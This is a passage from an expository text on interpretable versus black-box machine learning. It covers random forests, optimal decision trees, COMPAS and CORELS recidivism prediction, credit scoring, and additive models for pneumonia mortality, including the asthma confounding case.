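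Voting helps because the trees make different mistakes. If three trees each err on 30% of cases, independently of one another, the majority errs on only 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%. Real trees learn from overlapping data, so their mistakes are related. For numerical predictions, if each of B trees has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

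Adding trees reduces only the part of the variance that the trees do not share. If the correlation between trees is 0.5, even an unlimited number of them can only halve the variance of a single tree. Randomly choosing which inputs are available at each split lowers the correlation, because the trees cannot all begin with the same split.

Breiman compared the test errors of single CART trees and forests on ten datasets.

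| Dataset | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Ionosphere (radar returns) | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Soybean | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Satellite | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Shuttle | 0.062% | 0.007% |
| DNA | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on every dataset, but the size of the gain varied widely. It removed almost three quarters of the errors on letters but lowered the error rate on diabetes by only 1.1 points. This fits the distinction between noisy and noise-free problems, since a letter is nearly always recognisable, whereas diabetes is hard to predict from eight measurements. The large relative gain on the shuttle data is a drop from nine mistakes to one in 14,500 test cases.

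A forest can also overfit less than a single tree without predicting new cases better. In a heart-disease example from *How Ensemble Learning Balances Accuracy and Overfitting* (2025), a single tree had more than 95% accuracy on the training cases and about 8 points less on the test cases. The forest had 87% accuracy on the training cases and 86% on the test cases, so its test accuracy was about the same as the tree's.

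A person can explain a single tree's prediction by following the case down the tree. In a forest of 100 trees, the case follows 100 paths with different questions, and the prediction is decided by a vote across the trees, so no single path explains it.

Breiman advised choosing the most accurate model first and then trying to extract information from it. He tried this on data from 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables recorded for each. Logistic regression predicted survival incorrectly for 17.4% of held-out patients, and a forest did so for 12.3%. Predicting that everyone would survive would have been wrong for 20.6%. He then shuffled one variable at a time among the patients and recorded how much the forest's error rose. Two variables stood out, and they were close substitutes for each other. A forest that used only one of them had an error rate of 14.3%.

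A forest with one input is a curve that can be read off a graph, so a readable model kept more than half of the 19-variable forest's advantage over logistic regression. Breiman nonetheless presented the result as a success for black boxes. Logistic regression also did better with one of these variables (15.7%) than with all 19. Breiman chose the variables using the same 155 patients, so the figures for the smaller models are probably somewhat optimistic.

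### A boundary that trees cannot draw

Part of a single tree's disadvantage comes from the shape of its decision boundary. Each question compares one input with one number, so every leaf covers a rectangle. Suppose the answer is "yes" when input x is greater than input y. The true boundary is a diagonal line, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase.

One way to build the staircase is to cut the x axis into k equal strips and place one threshold on y in each, at the midpoint of the diagonal within that strip. This takes 2k leaves. In each strip, the tree misclassifies points in two triangles whose shorter sides are 1/(2k) long. Their combined area is 1/(4k²), so the error over all k strips is 1/(4k). Two leaves give an error of 25%, ten give 5% and 50 give 1%, while the rule "x is greater than y" has no error.

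No other tree that tests one input at a time can do better with the same number of leaves. If a leaf covers a stretch of the diagonal of width a, it contains a square of side a that the diagonal cuts in half. The leaf gives the same answer everywhere, so it is wrong on half of that square, an area of a²/2. The widths of all the stretches add up to 1, and the total error is smallest when they are equal. With 2k leaves, that minimum is again 1/(4k).

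A forest smooths out the steps that a single tree uses to approximate a diagonal boundary. Suppose each tree has ten leaves, errs on about 5% of cases and places its steps at different random positions. Just above the diagonal, slightly more than half of the trees predict "no", and just below it, slightly more than half predict "yes", so the majority vote follows the diagonal closely. But 100 such trees have 1,000 leaves in total, and a reader would struggle to work out that they only compare x with y.

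On some problems, a small tree is inaccurate and an accurate tree is hard to read, while a linear rule is both accurate and readable. A fair test of readable models therefore has to include a type of model that suits the problem. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) tested trees whose questions can combine several inputs. On artificial data generated by a model with two such questions, a two-question tree of this kind was right on 97.4% of test cases. The best tree with three single-input questions reached 89.3%, and a CART tree of the same size reached 86.6%. The data favoured combined questions by design, and a question that combines several inputs is harder to read than one about a single input.

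### Searching for the best small tree

Rudin's main objection is that Breiman judged all decision trees by CART's performance. CART never optimises the accuracy of the whole tree, and she doubts anyone could have done much better on 1984 computers. Programs can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

They have a huge number of trees to consider. A full tree four questions deep contains 15 questions, so with 100 possible questions there are 100¹⁵, or 10³⁰, ways to fill it in. Programs avoid checking each one by breaking the problem into smaller ones. Let E(D, d) be the fewest errors that a tree of depth d can make on a set of cases D. At depth zero the tree is a single leaf, and E is the number of cases with the less common answer. For greater depths, the program tries each question q, which divides D into D₁ and D₂, and keeps the smallest total:

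E(D, d) = min over q of [E(D₁, d − 1) + E(D₂, d − 1)]

The best subtree for one group of patients does not depend on the other group, so a program can search for each subtree separately. *MurTree* (2020) describes several ways to save time. Asking about fever and then cough isolates the same patients as asking about cough and then fever, so the program stores the result and reuses it. If the best tree so far makes 30 errors and one group must contribute at least 30, the program can skip the other group. To favour small trees, it can also add a penalty for each question. With a penalty of five, a question stays only if it removes at least five errors.

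Exact search can produce a more accurate model than greedy growth. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, compared the two on an artificial problem in which individual inputs are weak predictors of the answer. The exact method was right on every test case, the greedy tree on 92.1%, and a forest of 100 trees on 89.5%. The test set had only 38 cases, but on this problem the most readable model did not have to be the least accurate.

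Optimal trees have a smaller advantage over greedy trees on ordinary data. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison of the two, used 109 datasets. At maximum depths of three, four and five, optimal trees were 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points more accurate on new cases than greedy trees with the same limit. When CART, a greedy method, could grow trees to any depth, it was marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times larger. On one dataset with 10,000 training cases, the two methods were about equally accurate, but the optimal tree had eight leaves and the greedy tree had more than a hundred.

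Van der Linden and colleagues also tested whether such a thorough search inevitably overfits. It overfitted on small datasets when they fixed the tree's size in advance, but not when they chose the size by cross-validation. The methods did not converge with more data. Depth-limited greedy trees stopped improving, while unlimited ones kept growing, to tens of thousands of nodes on the largest datasets. When the true boundary was a sloping line, unlimited greedy trees were more accurate than small optimal ones but needed far more leaves, as the diagonal example suggests.

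These results support Rudin's point about readability more than her point about accuracy. Breiman mentions no depth limit for his CART trees. If he let them grow freely, a better search would probably have made them much smaller but hardly more accurate, and the forest would have kept most of its lead. Even the largest gain at equal depth, 1.7 points, would close only about a third of the average gap of 5 points in Breiman's table, although he used different datasets. Exact search can also be slow. In tests by van der Linden and colleagues, it took more than two hours to find the best tree of depth four with 300 possible questions and 100,000 cases.

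In addition to her evidence from trees, Rudin invokes the Rashomon effect and argues that Breiman probably counted only linear models and CART trees as simple. She also cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac and commented on Breiman's paper when it appeared. Hoadley's scorecard, which added up separate contributions from each input, slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

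### Extracting a few rules from many trees

Another approach is to grow many trees and keep only a few of their rules. Each path down a tree is a rule, such as "if the patient is on a ventilator and has more than eight diagnoses". In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) start with boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Their program then searches for a small set of rules whose weighted sum best predicts the recorded outcomes. It can also shorten a rule by dropping its last conditions.

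Two tests measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in a numerical outcome that the predictions account for. In one test, the models predicted household income from a US survey, and in the other, how long patients would stay in intensive care.

| Model | R², household income | R², intensive-care stay |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Ten extracted rules | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| All the boosted trees | 0.55 | 0.32 |

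The ten extracted rules closed about 80% of the gap between the single tree and the full model on income, and about 90% on intensive care. The full income model contained 32,000 rules. The single income tree had only four leaves, which makes the extracted rules look better by comparison, but they also beat several other kinds of tree-based model when Liu and colleagues held the number of rules equal. Across 25 datasets, sets of ten rules typically lost about 10% of the full model's R².

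The intensive-care rules fit on a scorecard. A reader starts with the average stay and adds or subtracts days for every rule that applies. For example, having at most seven distinct diagnoses subtracts 0.85 days, while having more than 21 adds 1.86. Only a specialist would understand some of the rules, because they refer to ventilator settings.

The rules come from a black box, but the program selects and weights them to fit the patients' actual stays rather than the black box's predictions. The scorecard is therefore a readable model that can replace the black box, rather than a post-hoc explanation of it.

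### Passing hard cases to a black box

Schwartz and colleagues keep both models and divide the cases between them. Their simplest method grows an ordinary tree, then chooses for each leaf whether to use the tree's predictions or a black box's. It uses the black box if the black box's error rate in that leaf, plus a fixed penalty, is lower than the tree's. Suppose the penalty is 5 percentage points. If the tree is wrong on 20% of the cases in a leaf and the black box on 6%, the method uses the black box, because 11 is less than 20. If the error rates are 8% and 4%, it uses the tree, because 9 is more than 8. Raising the penalty makes it use the tree more often.

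On a collection of 4,601 emails, where the task was to detect spam, accuracy fell as the tree answered more of them.

| Share of emails the tree answers | Accuracy of the combined model |
|---|---|
| None (black box alone) | 94.7% |
| 31% | 93.6% |
| 54% | 90.9% |
| 80% | 83.0% |

The accuracy loss grows steeply as the tree handles a larger share of the emails. If each larger share includes all the emails the tree already handled, the tree is about 4 percentage points less accurate than the black box on the first 31% of emails and about 30 points less accurate on the last 26%.

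Much of that loss may be due to the set-up, since crude data can make a readable model look much worse than it needs to be. In this test, the tree used only whether each measurement of an email was above or below the median. In a separate comparison on the same emails, Schwartz and colleagues used the full measurements and tuned the trees more carefully. Average accuracy over the whole range of shares was between 94% and 95%, compared with about 87% in the first test.

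Across 15 datasets, average accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 83.9% as the minimum share of cases the tree had to answer rose from a quarter to three quarters. This average looks better than it should, because on two of the datasets always giving the more common answer would have been just as accurate. More elaborate methods, including exact search, improved the average by less than a percentage point. Schwartz and colleagues partly explain this small gain by proving that if the black box is equally accurate everywhere and the ordinary tree is already about as good as any tree that answers every case, no other way of growing the tree can gain more than 12.5 points.

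Users of the combined model can see exactly which predictions have a complete explanation, which an approximate explanation of a black box cannot show them. But the combined model does not explain the cases that are hardest for the tree, and a doctor or a judge may most want reasons for those.

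## Predicting reoffending, loan default and life outcomes

Courts in the United States use risk scores when they decide on bail, sentencing and parole. One widely used tool, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), rates each person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Northpointe, later renamed equivant, developed COMPAS in 1998 and keeps its formula secret. By early 2018, COMPAS had been used to assess more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

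Many independent tests of COMPAS use records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica published with a 2016 investigation into racial bias. The records cover 7,214 people who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. They include each person's age, sex, charge and criminal history, and whether the person faced a new charge within two years. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and later researchers did the same.

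### Simple rivals to COMPAS

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with people recruited online and with small linear models. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) describes how Dressel and Farid tested the participants. They drew 1,000 Broward defendants at random and wrote a short description of each, giving age, sex, charge and past record. Each participant judged 50 defendants and learned after every answer whether it was right. Twenty participants judged each defendant, so Dressel and Farid could also take a majority vote.

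Their linear models were logistic regressions. One used the seven facts the participants had seen, and the other used only age and number of previous convictions. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports that more complicated models did not improve on the two-input one.

A linear model still requires some multiplication. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, had already matched COMPAS without any arithmetic. Their program, CORELS, searches for short lists of if-then rules. They ran it ten times on 6,907 of the Broward records, each time holding back a different tenth for testing. In seven of the ten runs it found these rules, though not always in this order:

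1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior convictions, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior convictions, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

The other three runs added one rule, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior convictions. The table combines these results with the accuracies for Dressel and Farid's tests reported in Bansak, Route Fifty and Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

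| Predictor | Accuracy | COMPAS on the same set of records |
|---|---|---|
| Average participant | 62% | 65.2% |
| Majority of 20 participants | 67.0% | 65.2% |
| Linear model, seven inputs | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| Linear model, two inputs | 67% | 65.4% |
| CORELS rule lists | 66.5% | 66.0% |

All these figures are low. In the records that Angelino and colleagues used, 46% of people reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend is right 54% of the time. They also tried random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between any of the methods. The pattern extends beyond Broward County. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review of research on predicting reoffending, found that logistic regression and random forests performed similarly.

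equivant objected to the two-input model in equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, arguing that Dressel and Farid had probably built and tested it on the same sample, which would make it look too accurate. The CORELS results largely answer this. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior convictions, CORELS found the same two rules in all ten runs, and the accuracy on the held-back records was again comparable to that of COMPAS. But the simple models did learn from Broward records, while COMPAS was already in use when the county collected them. A fairer contest would test both in a county that neither had seen.

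Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues raise a different objection in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*: even a small loss of accuracy matters to the people whose liberty is at stake. Over a million assessments, a loss of half a percentage point means 5,000 more wrong predictions. This is a good reason to care about small differences, but there are too few Broward records to measure them. With 6,907 people, the margin of error on a single accuracy figure is about 1.1 points either way. The simple models were slightly more accurate than COMPAS on these records, but either could be more accurate in reality.

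### How the participants saw the cases

The comparison with untrained people is the least secure of these results. Holsinger and colleagues point out that the descriptions contained almost only facts known to predict reoffending, whereas a judge has to find those facts in a long file. Participants also learned from feedback after each answer, which judges rarely receive.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and varied these conditions. With feedback, participants were right 64% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression. Without feedback, the participants' accuracy fell only to 62%.

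The results changed when Lin and colleagues asked about arrests for violent crime. Only 11% of the defendants were later arrested for one, so answering "no" every time would have been right 89% of the time. COMPAS and the logistic regression both matched that 89%, while the participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without. The participants predicted too many arrests even though the researchers had told them how rare such arrests were.

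Untrained people therefore matched COMPAS only in favourable conditions. This doesn't affect the comparison between readable and black-box models, because the logistic regression did at least as well as COMPAS in both tests.

### How CORELS proves that its list is the best

CORELS scores each list by adding the share of training cases it gets wrong to a penalty for each rule. For the list above, the penalty was 0.005, so a list with K rules scores

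share of errors + 0.005K

and the lowest score wins. Each run used 6,217 training cases, so an extra rule has to remove at least 32 errors to improve the score.

CORELS starts with about 122 possible conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". These can form about 25 billion lists of five rules, and far more lists that are longer, so it has to rule out most lists without checking them. It can do this because the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction, so later rules can't correct the mistakes of earlier ones. The errors made by the first few rules, plus their penalties, therefore set a minimum score for every list that begins with those rules.

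Suppose the best list so far has three rules and is wrong on 33.5% of cases, which gives it a score of 35%. If another list's first two rules have already misclassified 34.5% of cases, every list that begins with them will score at least 35.5%, so CORELS can discard all of those lists without checking each one.

Other shortcuts reduce the search further. If two unfinished lists contain the same conditions in a different order, they cover the same people, so CORELS keeps only the more accurate one. When people with identical inputs had different outcomes, any model must be wrong about some of them, so CORELS can add those unavoidable errors to the minimum it calculates for each unfinished list. The search ends when the program has scored or ruled out every possible list. Angelino and colleagues report that CORELS generally finds the best list within seconds and takes about ten minutes to prove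 it is the best.

The proof applies only to the score on the training data, and only to lists built from those conditions. A different kind of model might still predict new cases better, though the comparison with random forests and the other methods is evidence against that. With Breiman's greedy trees, there was always a doubt that a better small tree might exist. The proof removes that doubt for CORELS lists, so a poor result would show that the rules themselves were inadequate.

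### A secret model may be a simple one

Dressel and Farid wrote that COMPAS uses 137 inputs. Its owner, equivant, says that most of these concern a person's needs and that the risk score uses only six. Holsinger and colleagues, who have no ties to the company, also write that relatively few of the changeable circumstances COMPAS records contribute to the score. If that's right, COMPAS may be simple enough to understand, and it is a black box only because equivant keeps it secret. The obstacle to publishing the formula is commercial. Rudin doubts that any company could profit from selling a list of three rules.

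The match between CORELS and COMPAS is therefore weak evidence about whether complex models predict better, because COMPAS may not be complex. The comparisons with random forests and boosted trees are more informative.

The number of inputs also affects how often a typing error makes the score wrong. Rudin considers what would happen if people mistyped 1% of the answers. If the mistakes were independent, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers would contain at least one error. If the score used six inputs, about 6% of scores would be affected. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth while the formula is secret.

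Secrecy also makes it harder to investigate bias. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores and concluded that black defendants received higher scores than white defendants of the same age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a non-linear way. Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger, so a linear model could wrongly attribute part of the effect of age to race. ProPublica's model was a post-hoc explanation, and low fidelity to COMPAS could have led to a serious false accusation.

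Like COMPAS, the CORELS list wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones, and the disparity was similar. But the cause is easy to see, because the list uses only age, sex and prior convictions. Black defendants in the data averaged 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues also ran CORELS with race as a possible input, and none of the best lists used it. People may still think it unfair to rely on criminal records, but they can see the rules and challenge them directly.

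### Loan default

In 2018 FICO, the main US credit-scoring company, ran a competition to explain black-box models. The company supplied 23 facts about each borrower's credit history, along with whether the borrower defaulted on a loan. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers believed that no model could be both readable and accurate on these data. Rudin's team entered a readable model that adds up points within groups of related facts and then combines the group scores.

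Rudin and colleagues later compared this model with several others on accuracy and AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 72.7% | 0.799 |
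| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The readable model was the most accurate, but accuracies varied by about two points between test sets, so the order of the top five could easily be due to chance. Rudin and colleagues favour readable models, and researchers as keen on neural networks might have made them slightly more accurate. Even simpler models were about as accurate. A decision tree with seven leaves was right about 72% of the time, and an additive model using only 11 of the 23 facts reached 72.3%.

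The models were similarly accurate but relied on different inputs. Rudin and colleagues shuffled the values of each input in turn, as Breiman had done with his forest. Shuffling the share of available credit a borrower was using increased the logistic regression's loss, a measure of error, by 23%. It made almost no difference to the two-layer model, which relied more on the number of recent credit inquiries. A borrower could therefore get correct explanations of both models and still not know which facts had most to do with the risk of default.

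### Life outcomes

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested prediction with far more inputs. The data came from a study that had followed US children from birth. Researchers in 160 teams received almost 13,000 variables about 4,242 families, collected up to the child's ninth year. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

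Even the best entries predicted poorly, with an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple regression that Salganik and colleagues used as a baseline. The regression used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome, or something close to it, from when the child was nine.

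A shortage of data may explain some of the difficulty. The teams could see outcomes for only half of the families, about 2,100, so they had around six variables for every family. That makes overfitting hard to avoid, and a complex model might gain more from a much larger study. But the teams also tended to make their worst errors on the same families, and the size of an error depended more on the family than on the method. This suggests that much of what determined the outcomes was missing from the data.

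### Whether poor data hide a conflict

Simple models may have matched complex ones in these tests only because the data prevented every model from doing well. Farid similarly thinks COMPAS has reached a performance ceiling. The Broward records contain new charges rather than new crimes, and the two can differ systematically. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* gives the example that if a black person and a white person both reoffend, the black person is more likely to be arrested and convicted.

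Random errors in the outcomes shrink the differences between models, as with any label noise. Systematic errors are worse, because a model can learn to predict unequal policing and then score well on records that contain the same inequality. Comparing models on those records can't reveal the problem, whether or not the models are readable.

The participants' answers are consistent with a limit on accuracy that applies to both people and COMPAS. The participants' majority vote agreed with COMPAS on 69.2% of defendants, according to Dartmouth. Given the accuracy of each, both were wrong about roughly 18% of defendants, compared with about 11% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Some defendants were probably hard to predict from anything in the records, although people and COMPAS may also have made the same mistakes because both relied on age and criminal history.

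If missing information is what limits accuracy, a court that has only these records gains nothing from a black box. But better records could make more accurate predictions possible. Lin and colleagues studied two other groups of offenders and added ten facts about matters such as employment and drug use. The extra facts hardly changed the accuracy of their logistic regression but improved its ranking of people by risk. In one group, 9% of people returned to prison. The half that the model rated riskiest included 80% of them, compared with 74% for an existing assessment tool. Richer records might also contain patterns that only a complex model could use, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

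Accuracy on yes-or-no predictions can also hide differences between models. Suppose 60% of a group will reoffend. One model gives each member a 60% risk and another gives each a 95% risk. Both predict "yes" for everyone and are right 60% of the time, but the second greatly overstates the risk. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.36 for the second, where lower is better.

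Bansak found that, on the Broward data, boosted trees gave slightly more reliable predicted probabilities than logistic regression, although both used the same seven inputs. The accuracy figures do not show this small disadvantage of the simpler model. A rule list would probably lose more detail, because the list above could give only four levels of risk even if a court attached a probability to each rule.

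These datasets can't show how simple models would perform on problems with little noise. Breiman's forest far outperformed a single tree at recognising letters, where the inputs nearly determine the answer. On the Broward records, no method came close to an error rate as low as 30%, so there was little room for a similar gap.

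## Predicting death from pneumonia with additive models

Simple models lost almost no accuracy on the Broward records. Researchers working on pneumonia in the mid-1990s faced a harder choice, because their most accurate model was a neural network. They decided it was too risky to use on real patients and used logistic regression instead.

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, fitted eight models to the records of 9,847 adults with pneumonia and tested them on another 4,352. The work was part of a US project on cost-effective health care, which aimed to identify patients who could recover safely at home. All the patients studied were inpatients at one of 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and about 11% died. The models could use 46 findings from the first two days in hospital, such as age, blood pressure and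 X-ray results. The neural network had about 600 adjustable weights, while one of the simplest models needed nine findings and ten numbers.

The network's lead depends on the data and the measure. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on another pneumonia dataset the network's AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 patients described above, it led by only about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues instead measured the death rate among patients a model had called safe. Whether the models called 10% or 60% of patients safe, these rates were within one percentage point of one another.

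A difference of that size can still matter. When Cooper and colleagues repeated the test on new random splits of the data and used each model to classify 30% of patients as safe, 0.9% of the patients the network classified as safe died, compared with 1.5% for a nearest-neighbour method, a difference of six deaths per 1,000 patients classified as safe. But they calculated that reliably comparing logistic regression with any of the other models would take more than 27,000 patients.

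### The asthma rule

One of the eight methods produced if-then rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe how they tuned this method in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. Calling a patient low-risk who then dies is much worse than calling a survivor high-risk, so they gave the first mistake a larger penalty. With equal penalties, the rules classified 90% of test patients correctly, but almost 10% of those they called low-risk died. With a penalty 30 times as large for the worse mistake, accuracy fell to 45%, but only 1% of the low-risk group died, and that group included 35% of all patients. The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group, so the less accurate rules were more useful to them.

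Caruana, who had worked on the original study, reported with his colleagues that the program also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average, so a doctor who used the rule to decide whom to send home would have chosen the patients who most needed to stay.

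The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They could have removed the asthma input, for example, or retrained the network without asthma patients. But they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see its negative weight on asthma and change it.

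### Why the test patients could not reveal the problem

The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and received the same care, so the asthma pattern held for them too. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% for each of them has a Brier score of 0.0475 on the hospital's records. A model that predicts 25%, the figure a doctor needs when deciding whether to send someone home, has a worse score of 0.0875. Choosing the model with the lower test error therefore means choosing the one that dangerously underestimates the risk of sending asthma patients home.

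The records show how likely a patient is to die given the care that such patients usually receive, but the doctor needs to know how likely the patient is to die without that care. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which is not true of asthma patients. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have produced the missing data, but the researchers considered such a trial unethical because some severely ill patients would have gone home.

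More training data from the same hospitals would not have helped either, because the pattern did not come from overfitting or noise. Someone with enough medical knowledge to recognise the problem had to examine what the model had learned.

### How an additive model works

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a model that they hoped would be as accurate as a black box and still open to this kind of inspection. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the values. If p is the probability of death, the model is

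log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

The left-hand side is the log odds, which is 0 when p is 50% and about −2.2 when p is 10%. The constant β₀ sets the average risk, and each curve f shows how much one input raises or lowers it. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. An additive model can also fit a curve in which risk is flat until age 50, climbs steeply from 66 to 90 and then levels off, which is roughly what Caruana and colleagues found.

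The program builds the curves by boosting small trees. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a version called the explainable boosting machine, in which each tree uses only one input. At the start, all the curves are flat and every patient has a predicted risk of 11%, so the error is 0.89 for each patient who died and −0.11 for each survivor. The program fits a small tree to these errors using age alone. If 15% of patients over 67 died, their average error is 0.04, so the program raises the age curve very slightly for ages over 67. It then recalculates the errors and moves on to the next input, returning to age after the last one. Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds for the best results.

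All the trees that use age add up to a single function of age, so the model is readable even though it contains thousands of trees. A person can view the function as one graph, and a computer can store it as a lookup table. The small steps also keep the model from attributing a pattern that several inputs share entirely to the first input.

A sum of separate curves cannot represent inputs that matter only in combination, so Caruana and colleagues added some pairwise terms, each a function of two inputs that can be shown as a coloured map. With 46 inputs there are 1,035 possible pairs. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) describes a quick way to rank them. The program first fits the single curves and calculates the remaining errors. For each pair, it divides the patients into four groups with one cut on each input, and predicts each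 patient's remaining error as the average for their group. It tries every position for the two cuts and ranks the pairs by how much of the error the best position removes.

This test finds the pattern the greedy tree failed to learn, in which the answer is "yes" only when exactly one of two switches is on. The curve for each switch alone is flat, but the four combinations of the switches separate the answers perfectly. Cross-validation led to ten pairs in the pneumonia model, including age and cancer. Risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest.

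### Adding up and editing one patient's risk

A hypothetical 86-year-old patient has asthma and a temperature of 41.6°C. Caruana and colleagues report a contribution of about 0.35 for that age and at least 1 for that temperature. The asthma values below are invented, and the patient's other findings are assumed to add nothing.

| Term | As fitted | Asthma curve removed | Asthma curve redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
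| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Temperature 41.6°C | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Total | −1.15 | −0.85 | −0.55 |
| Probability of death | 24% | 30% | 37% |

The 2015 model again learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. An expert can remove or redraw the asthma curve without changing the others, and *GAM Changer* (2021) presents an interactive tool for such edits. The program centres every curve to average zero over the training patients, so removing one does not shift the predictions up or down overall. But the expert cannot determine from the records how high the new value should be, because the records contain no asthma patients who stayed at home.

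Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The original study had missed both patterns. The heart-rate curve exposed a further problem with the data. The database recorded any normal or missing value as zero, so 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero.

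A neural network can be tested by switching the asthma input from "no" to "yes" for every patient and measuring how the predictions change. This is feasible with 46 inputs, and it would probably have exposed the asthma problem. However, the result is an average, and the effect on some patients may be quite different. The test also requires predictions for unlikely combinations of findings. In an additive model without pairwise terms, an input's curve shows its whole effect on the log odds for every patient.

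### Accuracy on the two hospital datasets

Caruana and colleagues also fitted their models to a much larger dataset to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The dataset had 195,901 training patients and 100,823 test patients, with 3,956 inputs for each patient. About 9% of patients returned.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
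| Additive model, single curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs did best on pneumonia and nearly tied with the boosted trees on readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, but AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a conference talk, describes the additive model as equal to the best 1990s networks on the pneumonia data.

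Much of the additive model's lead over logistic regression in predicting death from pneumonia came from its finer inputs. The logistic regression used ranges chosen by medical experts, such as ages 76 to 79. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, most of its 0.014 lead. For readmission, the gap between logistic regression and the additive model with pairwise interactions was 0.031. The theory predicts a larger gap when there is enough data to fit a more flexible model.

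The readmission model, with 4,456 terms, is much harder to read. Caruana and colleagues therefore sort the terms for each patient by how much they add to the risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four terms were counts of hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. These terms help explain the prediction, but the six largest together account for only about 30% of the rise in log odds above the average patient's. The model meets Lipton's requirement that each part have a meaning, but the whole calculation is too long to work through by hand.

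### Other clinical predictions

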